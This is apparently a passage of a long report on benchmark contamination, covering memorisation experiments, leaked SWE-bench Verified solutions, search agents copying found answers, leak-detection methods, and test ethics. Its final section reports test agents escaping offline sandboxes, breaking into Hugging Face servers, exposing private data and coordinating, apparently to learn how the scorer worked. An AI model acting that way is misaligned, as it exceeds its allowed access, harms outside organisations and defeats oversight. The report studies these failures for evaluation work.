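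| Model and type of task | Score without exposure | Score with exposure | Gain (points) | Gain on reworded tasks | Gain on tasks with renamed data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

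None of these gains is likely to be due to chance, but they are small for 64 repetitions. A model that remembered every pairing would have gained 75 points. The actual gains are consistent with models remembering between 4% and 14% of the pairings and guessing the rest. They were small partly because Singh ran the adapters at about 28% to 44% of full strength and, for Gemma's database queries, used a high temperature. The experiment is strong evidence that exposure can raise a score, but it provides little evidence of the size of the effect in ordinary training. The larger model did not always gain more.

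Schaeffer and colleagues trained models from scratch instead of adding adapters. The models were tiny by current standards, with 34 million to 344 million parameters. Their training text contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test section of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require written-out solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those trained without any. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to nearly the maximum.

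These doses were also large. One copy of the test contains about 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the largest model trained on roughly 6.9 billion, so ten copies made up about 0.2% of its training text and 100 copies about 2%. In a collection of a trillion tokens, 100 copies would make up only 0.014%. Large commercial models may still be affected, because they are bigger, and *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which bigger models memorised more. It also describes evidence that models can memorise text by combining passages that only partly overlap, so slightly different copies on different websites may add up.

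For almost all the models, a single copy of the test in the training data made the reference solutions more predictable than Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that any amount of training on clean text could. Scores hardly changed, however, so a check for traces of exposure could find a leak that had no noticeable effect on them.

Even large score gains from contamination mostly disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH test problems or changed their numbers. The contaminated models' scores fell to roughly zero, the level of the uncontaminated ones. Further training on fresh text weakened the models' memory of the test, measured by how well they predicted the reference solutions. Additional training on MATH's separate practice problems had the same effect if the model had seen more than 10 copies of the test.

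Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little or no exposure, but it cut the scores of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40. The loss was greatest on long solutions. For the largest model with 316 copies, the same change reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400. Longer solutions give a model reciting from memory more chances to make a mistake. If each token has a 99.5% chance of being right, the model has a 61% chance of reciting 100 tokens without a mistake but only a 13% chance for 400. Multiple-choice tests lack this protection because the model has to remember only a letter or a short phrase.

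Rewording left Singh's gains almost unchanged but removed those in MATH, and the tasks explain much of the difference. Singh's reworded tasks kept the same code and the same correct value, so a model that remembered the pairing could still use it. In MATH, a small model had to recite a whole solution, and an unfamiliar opening was probably enough to stop it. Results from the 13-billion-parameter model trained on reworded items suggest that larger models depend less on exact wording. If a model's score drops on a reworded test, memorisation is a likely cause, but a steady score does not prove that the model has never seen the items.

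### The case of SWE-bench Verified

The most prominent recent case combines a leak with faulty scoring. SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, draws its 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. An agent reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI published this version in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version to remove unclear or unfair ones. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

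The first is that many of the tests were defective. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that were missing from the task description. In one task, the tests tried to load a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that were not part of the task.

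OpenAI chose tasks for the audit that a strong model found difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and the tasks outside the audit may also have faults. If all 82 were impossible, the maximum score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, so it was already close to that limit.

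OpenAI's other reason is that models had seen the solutions. The company first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly require. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this setting might have been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the software it was repairing. The model appears to have remembered this from Django's release notes, which would make the notes an example of a leaked source document.

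OpenAI also found evidence that the items themselves had leaked. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that a human programmer had added to fix the bug. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both a task's description and its fix when given little more than the task's identification number.

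These examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but they provide little evidence of how much this inflated the scores. OpenAI published its clearest examples but not the number of tasks each model remembered or an estimate of the effect. GPT-5 also had access to the official solutions and could have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks from memory, that would have added 6.2 points to its score. But skill or a lucky guess may explain some of the 31, and memory may have helped with easier tasks too.

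Defective tests lower scores by rejecting good work, while remembered solutions raise them by earning marks for recall. The two faults also interact. If a test accepts only the name the original programmer chose, an agent that solves the problem independently fails, while one that remembers the original solution passes. Two models of equal skill could therefore get different scores on the tasks with the worst tests. Correcting the tests would remove this advantage, but a model could still recite solutions to tasks with sound tests.

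Epoch AI's results page for *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it also found some remembered material, but less often than with SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete official fix.

### Answers found during the test

Agents that search the web can be contaminated even if their training data contained nothing from the test. Wang and colleagues ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, a web search agent, on six sets of medical questions with and without web access. The table below gives its scores and the share of questions for which it retrieved text containing both the question and the right answer.

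| Benchmark | Score without web access | Score with web access | Gain (points) | Questions with the answer in retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 medical questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
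| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |

Most searches are legitimate, since an agent may look up a dosage just as a doctor may, so the gains don't measure contamination. The last column gives an upper limit on how much the found answers contributed, because each one can turn at most one wrong answer into a right one. They account for at most 0.9 of the 12.2 points gained on MedXpertQA, and at most 2.0 of the 9.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

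On MedMCQA the limit is too high to be useful, but we can make a rough estimate. If the agent would have got 72.5% of the affected questions right without the web, finding the answers added at most 27.5% of 24.3 points, or 6.7 points. This is a large error for a benchmark, though less than half of the total gain. These limits are approximate because the method for detecting found answers missed some cases; on Medbullets it caught 83.3% of those that human reviewers identified.

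Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%. This matches a gap on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the 77 questions for which its search results included no sites associated with benchmarks or exams. The comparison assumes that those 77 questions were as hard as the rest. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did better on the questions without such sites, perhaps because it searches longer on hard questions and so finds more of these sites. With only 77 questions, the 20.8% also has a standard error of 4.6 points, which is larger than the gap. The 4% is therefore less reliable than the evidence that agents find answers and use them.

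That evidence is fairly direct. When the agent found the answer to a MedMCQA question without first finding a copy of the question that lacked the answer, it was right 97.5% of the time. In one transcript, it was still working through a clinical case when it found the answer on a homework-help site and immediately dropped its own reasoning. The pattern was weaker on MedXpertQA, where the agent answered only 16 of 22 such questions correctly.

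The amount of contamination varies greatly between agents. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, while Tongyi did so for 2.7% of the full set. An evaluator who compares two agents' scores on the same benchmark therefore has to check the search records of both. Cutting off web access would prevent the problem but also remove the skill that people use these agents for.

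## Detecting leaked test items and keeping tests fresh

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so most methods of detecting a leak look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour. The methods require access ranging from the complete training text to just a list of right and wrong answers. All of them can raise false alarms and miss real leaks, and only comparison with new items estimates how many points a leak added.

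### Searching the training text

A developer who has the training text can search it for test items. The software splits each item into overlapping, fixed-length runs of words and flags the item if any run also appears in the training text. Short runs produce many accidental matches, while long runs miss lightly edited items. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that the check of GPT-3's training data and a later study of a public web collection used different run lengths, so their results are not directly comparable.

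Quoted material is a typical source of false alarms in searches for leaked test items. SQuAD, a reading test, is built on Wikipedia passages, so a search can flag its items in any training data that includes Wikipedia, even if the questions and answers never leaked. Searches for matching wording also miss paraphrases and translations. Searching by meaning catches some of them, but Al-Lawati and colleagues note that it can also discard a lot of harmless text. Developers usually search once, before training, so they miss test material that arrives later, for example in text written by another contaminated model. Outsiders have to rely on the developer's report of what the search found.

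### How easily the model predicts the test

Training makes a model assign high probability to its training text. If an evaluator can see the probability of each token, a test item that the model predicts unusually well may have leaked into the training data. The simplest score averages the log probabilities of all the tokens in an item. Another, called Min-K%, averages only those of the least predictable tokens, on the theory that text seen in training contains few very improbable tokens. Conventional prose can produce false positives because any model predicts it well, and a memorised item full of rare symbols may be missed.

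Researchers usually report how often a detector gives a text the model saw in training a more suspicious score than an unseen one. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Braun cites work by Duan and others on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in which detectors did barely better than chance when the seen and unseen texts came from the same collection. Better results elsewhere often came from comparing old seen texts with newer unseen ones, which a classifier could tell apart by topic and style without consulting the model.

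Researchers with access to a model's weights can check its internal activity for signs that it has seen test items before. Braun tried this and detected no contamination, even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. The one result that looked significant (P = 0.0075) was no longer significant (P = 0.0745) once Braun accounted for uncertainty in a correction the method depends on.

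Detection is harder still with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Developers often train them on worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to right answers. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods at both stages. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, using solutions from a stronger model. It scored 47.2% on average, compared with 38.4% after the same training without the test questions. At this stage, three probability scores distinguished seen from unseen questions 73% of the time on average, and a method that also used a reference model did so 89% of the time.

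Reinforcement learning on other problems then hid much of the evidence. The detector's average-probability score fell from 75% to 61%, and came close to chance with longer training. Exposure to the test still raised the model's results. It scored 45.6%, against 40.5% for a model with the same two stages of training and no exposure. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compared the model with one that had no reinforcement learning. They traced the drop in detection to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far a single update can move the model. Without clipping, the detector's score fell by only about 2 points.

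When models that could already reason were contaminated in the final stage of training, most of the detectors were near chance from the start, even though one 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. That model had also become more confident on similar questions it had never seen, so its confidence no longer distinguished the leaked ones. The leaks were deliberate and the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may memorise more. Even so, passing such a check is little evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated.

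### The order test

An evaluator who uses probability scores must decide how high a score is suspicious. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) avoid that judgment in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* by comparing the probability a model assigns to a test file in its published order with the probability it assigns to the same items shuffled. If the model never trained on the file and the order is arbitrary, the published order should be no more probable than a shuffled one. A model that trained on the file may have memorised the order and so assign it a higher probability.

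The evaluator joins the items into one long text, records its probability, shuffles the items and repeats. With *m* shuffles, of which *k* turn out more probable than the published order, the p-value is

*p* = (*k* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1)

With 99 shuffles there are 100 orders to compare, and an unexposed model has a 1% chance of ranking the published one first. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.01, however strongly the model prefers the published order. If the model ranks four shuffles above the published order, the p-value is 0.05. An auditor who checks 100 files should expect about one unexposed file to reach 0.01 by chance, so convincing evidence requires a far smaller p-value and therefore many more shuffles.

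A second version of the test gets smaller p-values from the same amount of computing. It splits the file into, say, 50 groups of 20 items and compares the log probability of each group's published order with the average for its shuffles, so it can detect a difference that is small but consistent across groups. Suppose the published order scores 2 units higher on average, with a standard deviation of 4 across groups. The average difference is then 2 ÷ (4 ÷ √50) = 3.5 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value below 0.001.

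Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test files, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. For all seven files with at least 10 copies, the simple test gave the smallest p-value it could, and the grouped version gave about 2 in 100 billion for one of them. The test did not detect the three files with a single copy. In further runs, detection began at around four copies. Missing single copies may matter little for scores, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that a single copy hardly changed them, though their models were even smaller.

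The test gives false alarms when the order of items is meaningful, such as when items are numbered or near-duplicates are placed side by side. It flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files on at least one of two models that could not have seen them, because one model was older than MMLU and the other was trained only on medical papers. Oren and colleagues ask creators to shuffle their items before publication and to say they did, which costs nothing.

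Across four open models and seven other benchmarks, the only notable result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. With 28 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time, so Oren and colleagues treat the result as borderline. The test also does not detect paraphrases, source documents or items that leaked one at a time, and a developer who wanted to cheat could defeat it by shuffling the benchmark file before training.

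### Audits that see only the model's output

Many companies no longer show token probabilities for their commercial models. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, describe an audit that works without them. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a text and asks for the next token, then asks again after adding extracts from similar texts. The extracts help the model predict an unfamiliar text, but they tend to disturb predictions that were already right when the model has memorised the text. With one patent from a model's training data, the extracts made 11 correct predictions wrong and corrected 2, while with a newer patent they made 1 wrong and corrected 10. The audit's score is the share of these changes that were for the worse, which was 85% for the first patent and 9% for the newer one.

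Only about one prediction in ten changes, so the method concentrates on words that the text shares with the extracts. It needs at most 3,200 requests to check 100 texts. Lau and colleagues used 11 open models whose training data is known to compare it with methods that use probabilities.

| Method | Seen collection ranked above unseen | Seen collections caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 58.5% | 12.0% |
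| Least predictable tokens (Min-K%) | 59.9% | 13.4% |
| Probability adjusted for how far the text compresses | 75.9% | 14.7% |
| Change in probability after similar text | 96.1% | 69.8% |
| Change in predicted token after similar text (Lau and colleagues) | 95.2% | 89.3% |

If 20 out of 100 collections of text had leaked, average probability would flag two or three of them and four clean ones at the threshold used in the last column, so most of its alarms would be false. The new method would flag about 18 leaked collections and again four clean ones. Its advantage may be smaller than this suggests, because the unseen collections were all newer than the models and so may have differed in subject and style. Lau and colleagues answer that a difference in subject would not easily explain why helpful context makes predictions worse.

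The audit worked much less well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token only about 1% of the time. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued the text, but texts that were very probably in their training data scored close to texts from 2026. For all five models, the audit found no more evidence of training on MMLU, which is all over the internet, than on the new material. Lau and colleagues suspect that strong models already predict such text almost perfectly, so the extracts can change few predictions. If so, the method will work less well as models improve.

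### Comparison with new or matched items

An evaluator who can only submit questions and read the answers can look for leaked items by comparing scores on the old test with scores on a new one. The fresh version of GSM8K matches the original on the share of people who solved each problem, the number of steps and the size of the answers. False alarms usually occur because the new test is slightly harder. Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 old items and 76% on 1,000 new ones. Chance would rarely produce that gap, but a difference in difficulty easily could. If a model trained before the old test existed also drops by 3 points, a leak could account for only the remaining 1 point.

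Matching benchmark tasks with comparable ones is difficult even when there are plenty to choose from. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) paired SWE-bench Verified tasks with other bug fixes from the same projects that were similar in date, length and complexity. They gave two models the bug report and the project's name, but not the code, and asked which files the programmers had changed. A model that remembers the benchmark's fixes should do better on those tasks than on the matched ones.

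Nearly half of the 199 pairs were unusable because at least one of the two bug reports named the file. On the remaining 100, GPT-4.1 included a correct file in its three guesses for 71% of benchmark tasks and 61% of those outside the benchmark, a gap of 10 points (95% confidence interval −3 to +23). For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the gap was 7 points (−7 to +21). Both intervals include zero, but the study was too small to detect a 10-point gap reliably, which would take about 350 usable pairs. If half the pairs always drop out, SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks could supply only about 250.

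Two biases would remain even with a larger sample. The comparison tasks were also public, so the models may have seen those too, which would shrink the gap. Engineers had also picked the benchmark's tasks for their clear descriptions, which could widen the gap even if the models had memorized nothing.

In a second probe, the models had to write the fix itself. The scoring program reported a match in 3 of 168 answers. Human reviewers checked a sample and found five answers that reproduced the fix. The program had matched only one of these, and its other two matches were false. Yang and colleagues had decided beforehand to draw no conclusions from this probe unless the program passed validation, so they drew none. Without the check, the three matches might have seemed to show that models rarely reproduce fixes.

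The same audit examined nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for three kinds of leak: through training, through retrieval during the test and through the harness. It could not rule out a leak in any of the 27 combinations, partly because its rules treated missing evidence as unknown instead of as safe. It confirmed actual leaks in four set-ups, all through the harness or related test software. Judging whether a set-up had an actual leak was hard, and the two reviewers at first agreed on only four of the nine verdicts.

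### Improbable patterns of answers

When exam boards have only the answer sheets, they can still look for candidates who fail easy questions and pass hard ones, and use item response theory to calculate how unlikely a given pattern is. For example, on a test of ten easy items (*b* = −1) and ten hard ones (*b* = 1), all with *a* = 1.5, a system of average ability should get about eight easy items and two hard ones right. Another system might also score 10 out of 20 but get five easy items and five hard ones right. Among systems with that total, whatever their ability, only about one in 650 would get five or more of the hard items right.

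A model may get hard items right and easy ones wrong because the hard items leaked, but uneven skills could produce the same pattern. A model trained heavily on law may answer difficult legal questions and fail at simple arithmetic, and a calculation that assumes a single ability will flag it. If the whole test leaked, the model's answers will look like those of a very able system, and the calculation won't flag them. Item difficulty also has to be estimated from systems that had not seen the items, because otherwise a leaked hard item will look easy.

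Such a check is more useful for starting an investigation than for settling one. OpenAI began to doubt SWE-bench Verified after models had improbable successes on it, but the convincing evidence was the text that the models could reproduce.

### Salvaging a leaked test

Evaluators who find a leak may try to keep only the clean items. This is harder with several models, because each has seen different items and a fair comparison needs one list for all. Suppose an evaluator lists 100 apparently clean items for each of two models, and each list wrongly includes 10 that leaked to its model. If the lists share only 30 items, as many as 20 of those could have leaked to one model or the other.

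Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, simulated four models with a target of at most 10% contaminated items. When they kept only the items judged clean for all four models separately, 36.6% were contaminated. Their method, which tests each item against all the models together, reduced this to 3.8%. It needs examples that every model is known to have trained on, and it depends on the underlying detector. If the detector cannot tell whether a model has seen an item, as with many reasoning models, a method that keeps contamination within the target will select hardly any items.

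Other methods leave the test items unchanged and try to suppress the model's memory of them while it answers. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, observed that a contaminated model's repeated answers to a leaked question cluster around one fixed response. Whenever the model starts to follow that response, their method lowers the probability of the response's next token to that of the second most likely token. They also show that comparing average scores made earlier corrections look better than they were. For example, if a clean model solves each of two questions 50% of the time and the corrected model solves one 20% of the time and the other 80%, the averages match but the solve rate for each question is off by 30 percentage points. Checking this requires a clean copy of the same model, which nobody outside the company has for a commercial system.

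### Keeping new tests from leaking

Prevention is more promising than repair, but each measure blocks only some of the five routes by which a model can learn an answer.

| Measure | Main route it blocks | What it leaves open | Continuing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items | Copies of the test in training text | Source documents, known outcomes, familiar patterns, answers found by searching | Someone trusted must run every test |
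| Items dated after training | Copies of the test, outcomes already known | Familiar patterns, older sources, answers found by searching | New items for each generation of models |
| Regenerated items | Recital of exact wording | Source documents, familiar patterns, facts that the change leaves intact | Checking that each version is correct and equally hard |
| Encrypted files | Automatic copying of web pages | Anyone who reposts the decrypted items, and every other route | Very little |
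| Marker strings | Accidental use by developers who filter for them | Copies without the marker, and every other route | Very little, but developers must cooperate |
| Questions released only as internal model data | Training on the question text | Recovery of the text, source documents, familiar patterns | Storage and translation for each model |

Test items stay private only if the developer never receives them. Testing a commercial model normally means sending every question to the company's computers, which may log it. A secure computing environment can run the model on the test without showing the developer the questions or the tester the model's internals. Al-Lawati and colleagues mention one such system, TRUCE, but add that central testing limits how often people can test and puts small open-source projects at a disadvantage.

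Using recent items to avoid leaks requires knowing when a model's training ended. Lau and colleagues could find no published training cutoff for Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so even their texts from 2026 might not have been new to those models. Some projects build items automatically from recent news or updated facts, which lowers the cost of writing them. But once published, the items can enter the next model's training data within months.

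Regenerating a test item can be as simple as reordering the options, replacing words with synonyms or renaming the variables in a program. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite evidence that newer models have already trained on material altered in these ways. Changing a number can also make a problem easier or unsolvable, so someone has to check every version.

A marker string is a long random code that a test's creators put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it, and outsiders can ask a model to complete it. If the model succeeds, its training data probably included one of the files, though the code may have come from an article about the benchmark. Encrypting the files and publishing the key alongside them prevents software that copies web pages in bulk from collecting readable questions, but a person can still open a file and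 post the questions.

In the most ambitious proposal, from Al-Lawati and colleagues, test creators would publish the answers but replace each question with the large set of internal numbers that a model computes from it and uses to write its answer. Ordinary training needs the words of the question, so it wouldn't work on the published test. Other models would take the test using a mathematical translation of the numbers. For 100,000 tokens of questions, the numbers from one older model take up 50 gigabytes, or about 350 megabytes after heavy compression, while the plain text takes up less than one megabyte.

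The plan suits single questions better than conversations or agent tasks, where the model's actions change what comes next. Researchers have already recovered text from such numbers, though less easily with newer designs. It also seems possible to simply ask a model that can continue from the numbers to repeat the question. Until somebody has run a full benchmark this way and tried to break it, keeping test questions secret and replacing them often is safer.

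### The conflict with open science

Outsiders can find and correct errors in an open test. Schaeffer and colleagues could find the scoring error in a popular harness because the code and the benchmark's reference solutions were public. With a private test, outsiders cannot look for wrong answers, judge whether the questions measure the ability the test is named for, or rescore the responses with a different rule. They have to trust that the holder is competent and independent, and its independence is harder to trust if it sells services to the companies it tests.

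This conflict has long existed in educational testing. An exam board may keep a large bank of calibrated items, show each candidate a small part of it, limit how often any item appears, and retire items that have become too familiar. It tries out new items by including them, unscored, in live exams. Outsiders see sample questions, technical reports, and sometimes retired papers.

AI evaluators could copy much of this. If each test drew 100 items at random from a bank of 5,000, a company that had 20 versions of its model tested would receive about a third of the bank, whereas a fixed test would be fully exposed after the first run. Using only 100 items makes scores less precise. For example, a score of 70% would have a standard error of 4.6 points. The draws also need to be equally difficult, and calibrating 5,000 items takes more independent systems than AI evaluators usually have. Exam boards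 have another advantage, because their candidates sit in a supervised room and remember only part of what they read.

A partial release would ease the conflict. The creators could write 1,000 items, publish 500 chosen at random and keep the rest private. Outsiders could inspect and reuse the public half, which fairly represents the whole. Because the published items were chosen at random, a model that later does better on them than on the private items has probably benefited from their publication. Yang and colleagues tried to approximate this comparison by matching. At scores near 70%, the gap between the halves has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the check would reliably detect inflation of about 8 points but could miss inflation of 3 points. Testing several models before publication would show whether one half happened to be easier. A trusted keeper would still have to hold the private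 half, but could publish it when the test is retired so that others can check the old results.

### Retiring tests or trusting the ranking

Some evaluators conclude that tests should be replaced often. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified less than two years after publishing it, and the makers of continually updated benchmarks plan for replacement from the start. But replacing a test makes it harder to measure progress. Suppose last year's model scored 60% on the old test and scores 52% on the new one. If the new test is 8 points harder, a new model's 70% on it corresponds to roughly 78% on the old test. But if leaked answers added 8 points to the older model's 60%, the tests are equally hard and the new model's score needs no adjustment. Running several older models with different training data helps to separate the two explanations, provided their developers still offer them.

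Others would keep the old test but use it only to rank the models. Ndzomga argued for rankings because of cost, but the argument also applies to leaks. If every developer trained on the same web pages, every score may be too high by a similar amount, and the best model still comes first. Keeping the test also preserves years of comparable results.

The evidence that leaks inflate every model's score equally is weak. In Singh's experiment, the gain from the same exposure varied with the model and the type of task, and search agents differ in how often they come across the answers. A developer may also deliberately train on the test to improve its ranking, and Wang and colleagues showed that this can leave little trace. Rankings on an old public test are good enough for a buyer when the gaps between models are much larger than any plausible gain from a leak. They are of little use to a regulator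 with a fixed threshold, because a leak that raised every score equally would preserve the ranking but could still lift models above the threshold.

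## Keeping tests from harming people and outside systems

Tests can harm people, and researchers who study people have established ways of preventing this. Before recruitment starts, an ethics committee weighs the plan's risks against its expected benefits. Participants give informed consent, meaning they know what will happen to them and can leave at any time. If a study depends on deceiving them, the researchers explain the deception afterwards (debriefing). Stopping rules fix in advance which events will end a trial early, such as a certain number of serious side effects. Many teams also begin with a small pilot, so that a mistake in the design affects few people.

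Romero-Severson and colleagues used several of these safeguards in their pilot at Los Alamos. A review board approved the design before the ten volunteers enrolled. The volunteers gave written consent and completed the required laboratory training, and observers watched them work. Research without federal funding may not need a formal review, but the team advises seeking one anyway.

Such safeguards protect the people in a study. US federal rules define a human subject as a living person whom researchers study by interacting with them or by using their identifiable private information. An AI company that runs an agent on a benchmark has no human subjects in this sense, so an ethics committee would not normally see the plan. But an agent with internet access can reach people who never agreed to take part and don't know about the test. Thousands of copies can also run at once, so harm can spread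 before a supervisor reads a transcript.

### An experiment on people who did not know

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone whose mind changes awards the commenter a "delta", which researchers can use to measure persuasion. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team used accounts on the forum that passed as ordinary users to post more than 1,700 comments written by language models.

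Each poster received one of three kinds of comment, chosen at random. Generic comments used only the post. A second kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Personalised comments used the post and the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier Reddit activity. The instructions given to that model falsely stated that the users had consented.

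The team's draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one, because human commenters choose which posts to answer and the team randomised only which version of the AI replied.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Their rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and they objected that nobody had agreed to take part. Some of the comments were written as if by a rape survivor or by a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

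The researchers replied that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, because people respond differently when they know they are arguing with a machine. They said they had screened every comment for harmful content before posting it, and that the danger of AI manipulation justified the study. A university ethics commission had reviewed the plan beforehand and advised the team to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

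The researchers were right that disclosure changes what a study like this measures, but they had alternatives. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion without posting anything, by having models answer old posts from the same forum and asking evaluators to rate the replies. Ratings are a poorer measure of persuasion than whether people change their minds. A closer substitute would be to recruit people who agree to debate strangers, knowing that some may be machines, and to debrief them afterwards. This loses some realism, but that seems worth it to avoid deceiving people about a rape. Reading the comments in advance gave little protection, since the team approved one from an invented rape survivor. A comment can be polite and harmless in itself and still mislead people about who wrote it.

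### Harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks

Having beginners practise with a dangerous virus is unacceptable even if they consent, so biologists use safer tasks instead. The Los Alamos volunteers made bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, and the larger biology trial described earlier also used low-risk materials. Romero-Severson and colleagues also require that no likely mistake in such a task create a hazard. This rules out a task involving two harmless chemicals that become dangerous when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing them.

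Researchers then have to infer from the harmless task how much AI would help with the dangerous one. Suppose AI doubles a beginner's chance of success in the laboratory from 10% to 20%, and an attack also requires other steps, such as obtaining materials, that together succeed 10% of the time. If AI has no effect on those other steps, the chance of a complete attack doubles too, from 1% to 2%. If AI also raises the chance of completing the other steps to 15%, the chance of a complete attack triples to 3%, even though the laboratory result is the same.

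Substituting harmless laboratory work can also make AI's help look larger or smaller than it would be on a dangerous task. A chatbot will readily explain how to grow harmless bacteria but may refuse to help with a dangerous species, so the study can overestimate how much a model with its safeguards on would help an attacker. The study can also underestimate AI's advantage, because the internet is full of instructions for common, harmless procedures, and the control group may therefore do better than it would on a dangerous task.

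The Los Alamos task was too easy to reveal much. After two attempts, four of the five people with AI and three of the five without it had finished, although an expert had helped those who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making such tasks harder by shortening the time, leaving out ingredients or mislabelling samples. This would make more people without AI fail, but a mislabelled tube may not be what stops a real attacker.

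Their more useful advice is to start from an explicit description of the attacker. A study of a lone attacker with little money should not provide an expensive laboratory. If the attacker would need a certain amount of a toxin, the study should measure how much of a harmless compound people can make. If a large study finds that AI barely helps beginners with the harmless task, that is reassuring about a real task that is harder in the same ways. A finding that AI helps a lot is weaker evidence, because beginners may still fail at the real task.

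Cybersecurity testers also use a substitute, a simulated network called a cyber range, which an agent attacks instead of a real one. Bacteria stay in the lab, but the computers running a cyber range may be connected to the real internet.

### Three cybersecurity tests that reached real targets

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, each discovered that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations. OpenAI's barriers had failed, Anthropic had wrongly believed its barriers were in place, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. All three ran the models without some of the safeguards used in the public versions, to find out what the models could do.

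OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a benchmark of 898 tasks in which agents attack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work offline and alone. They bypassed both restrictions and, from 10 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained limited private data and credentials, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

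Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The testers had unintentionally given many of the agents an impossible task. OpenAI describes the agents' search for solutions online as a main cause, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

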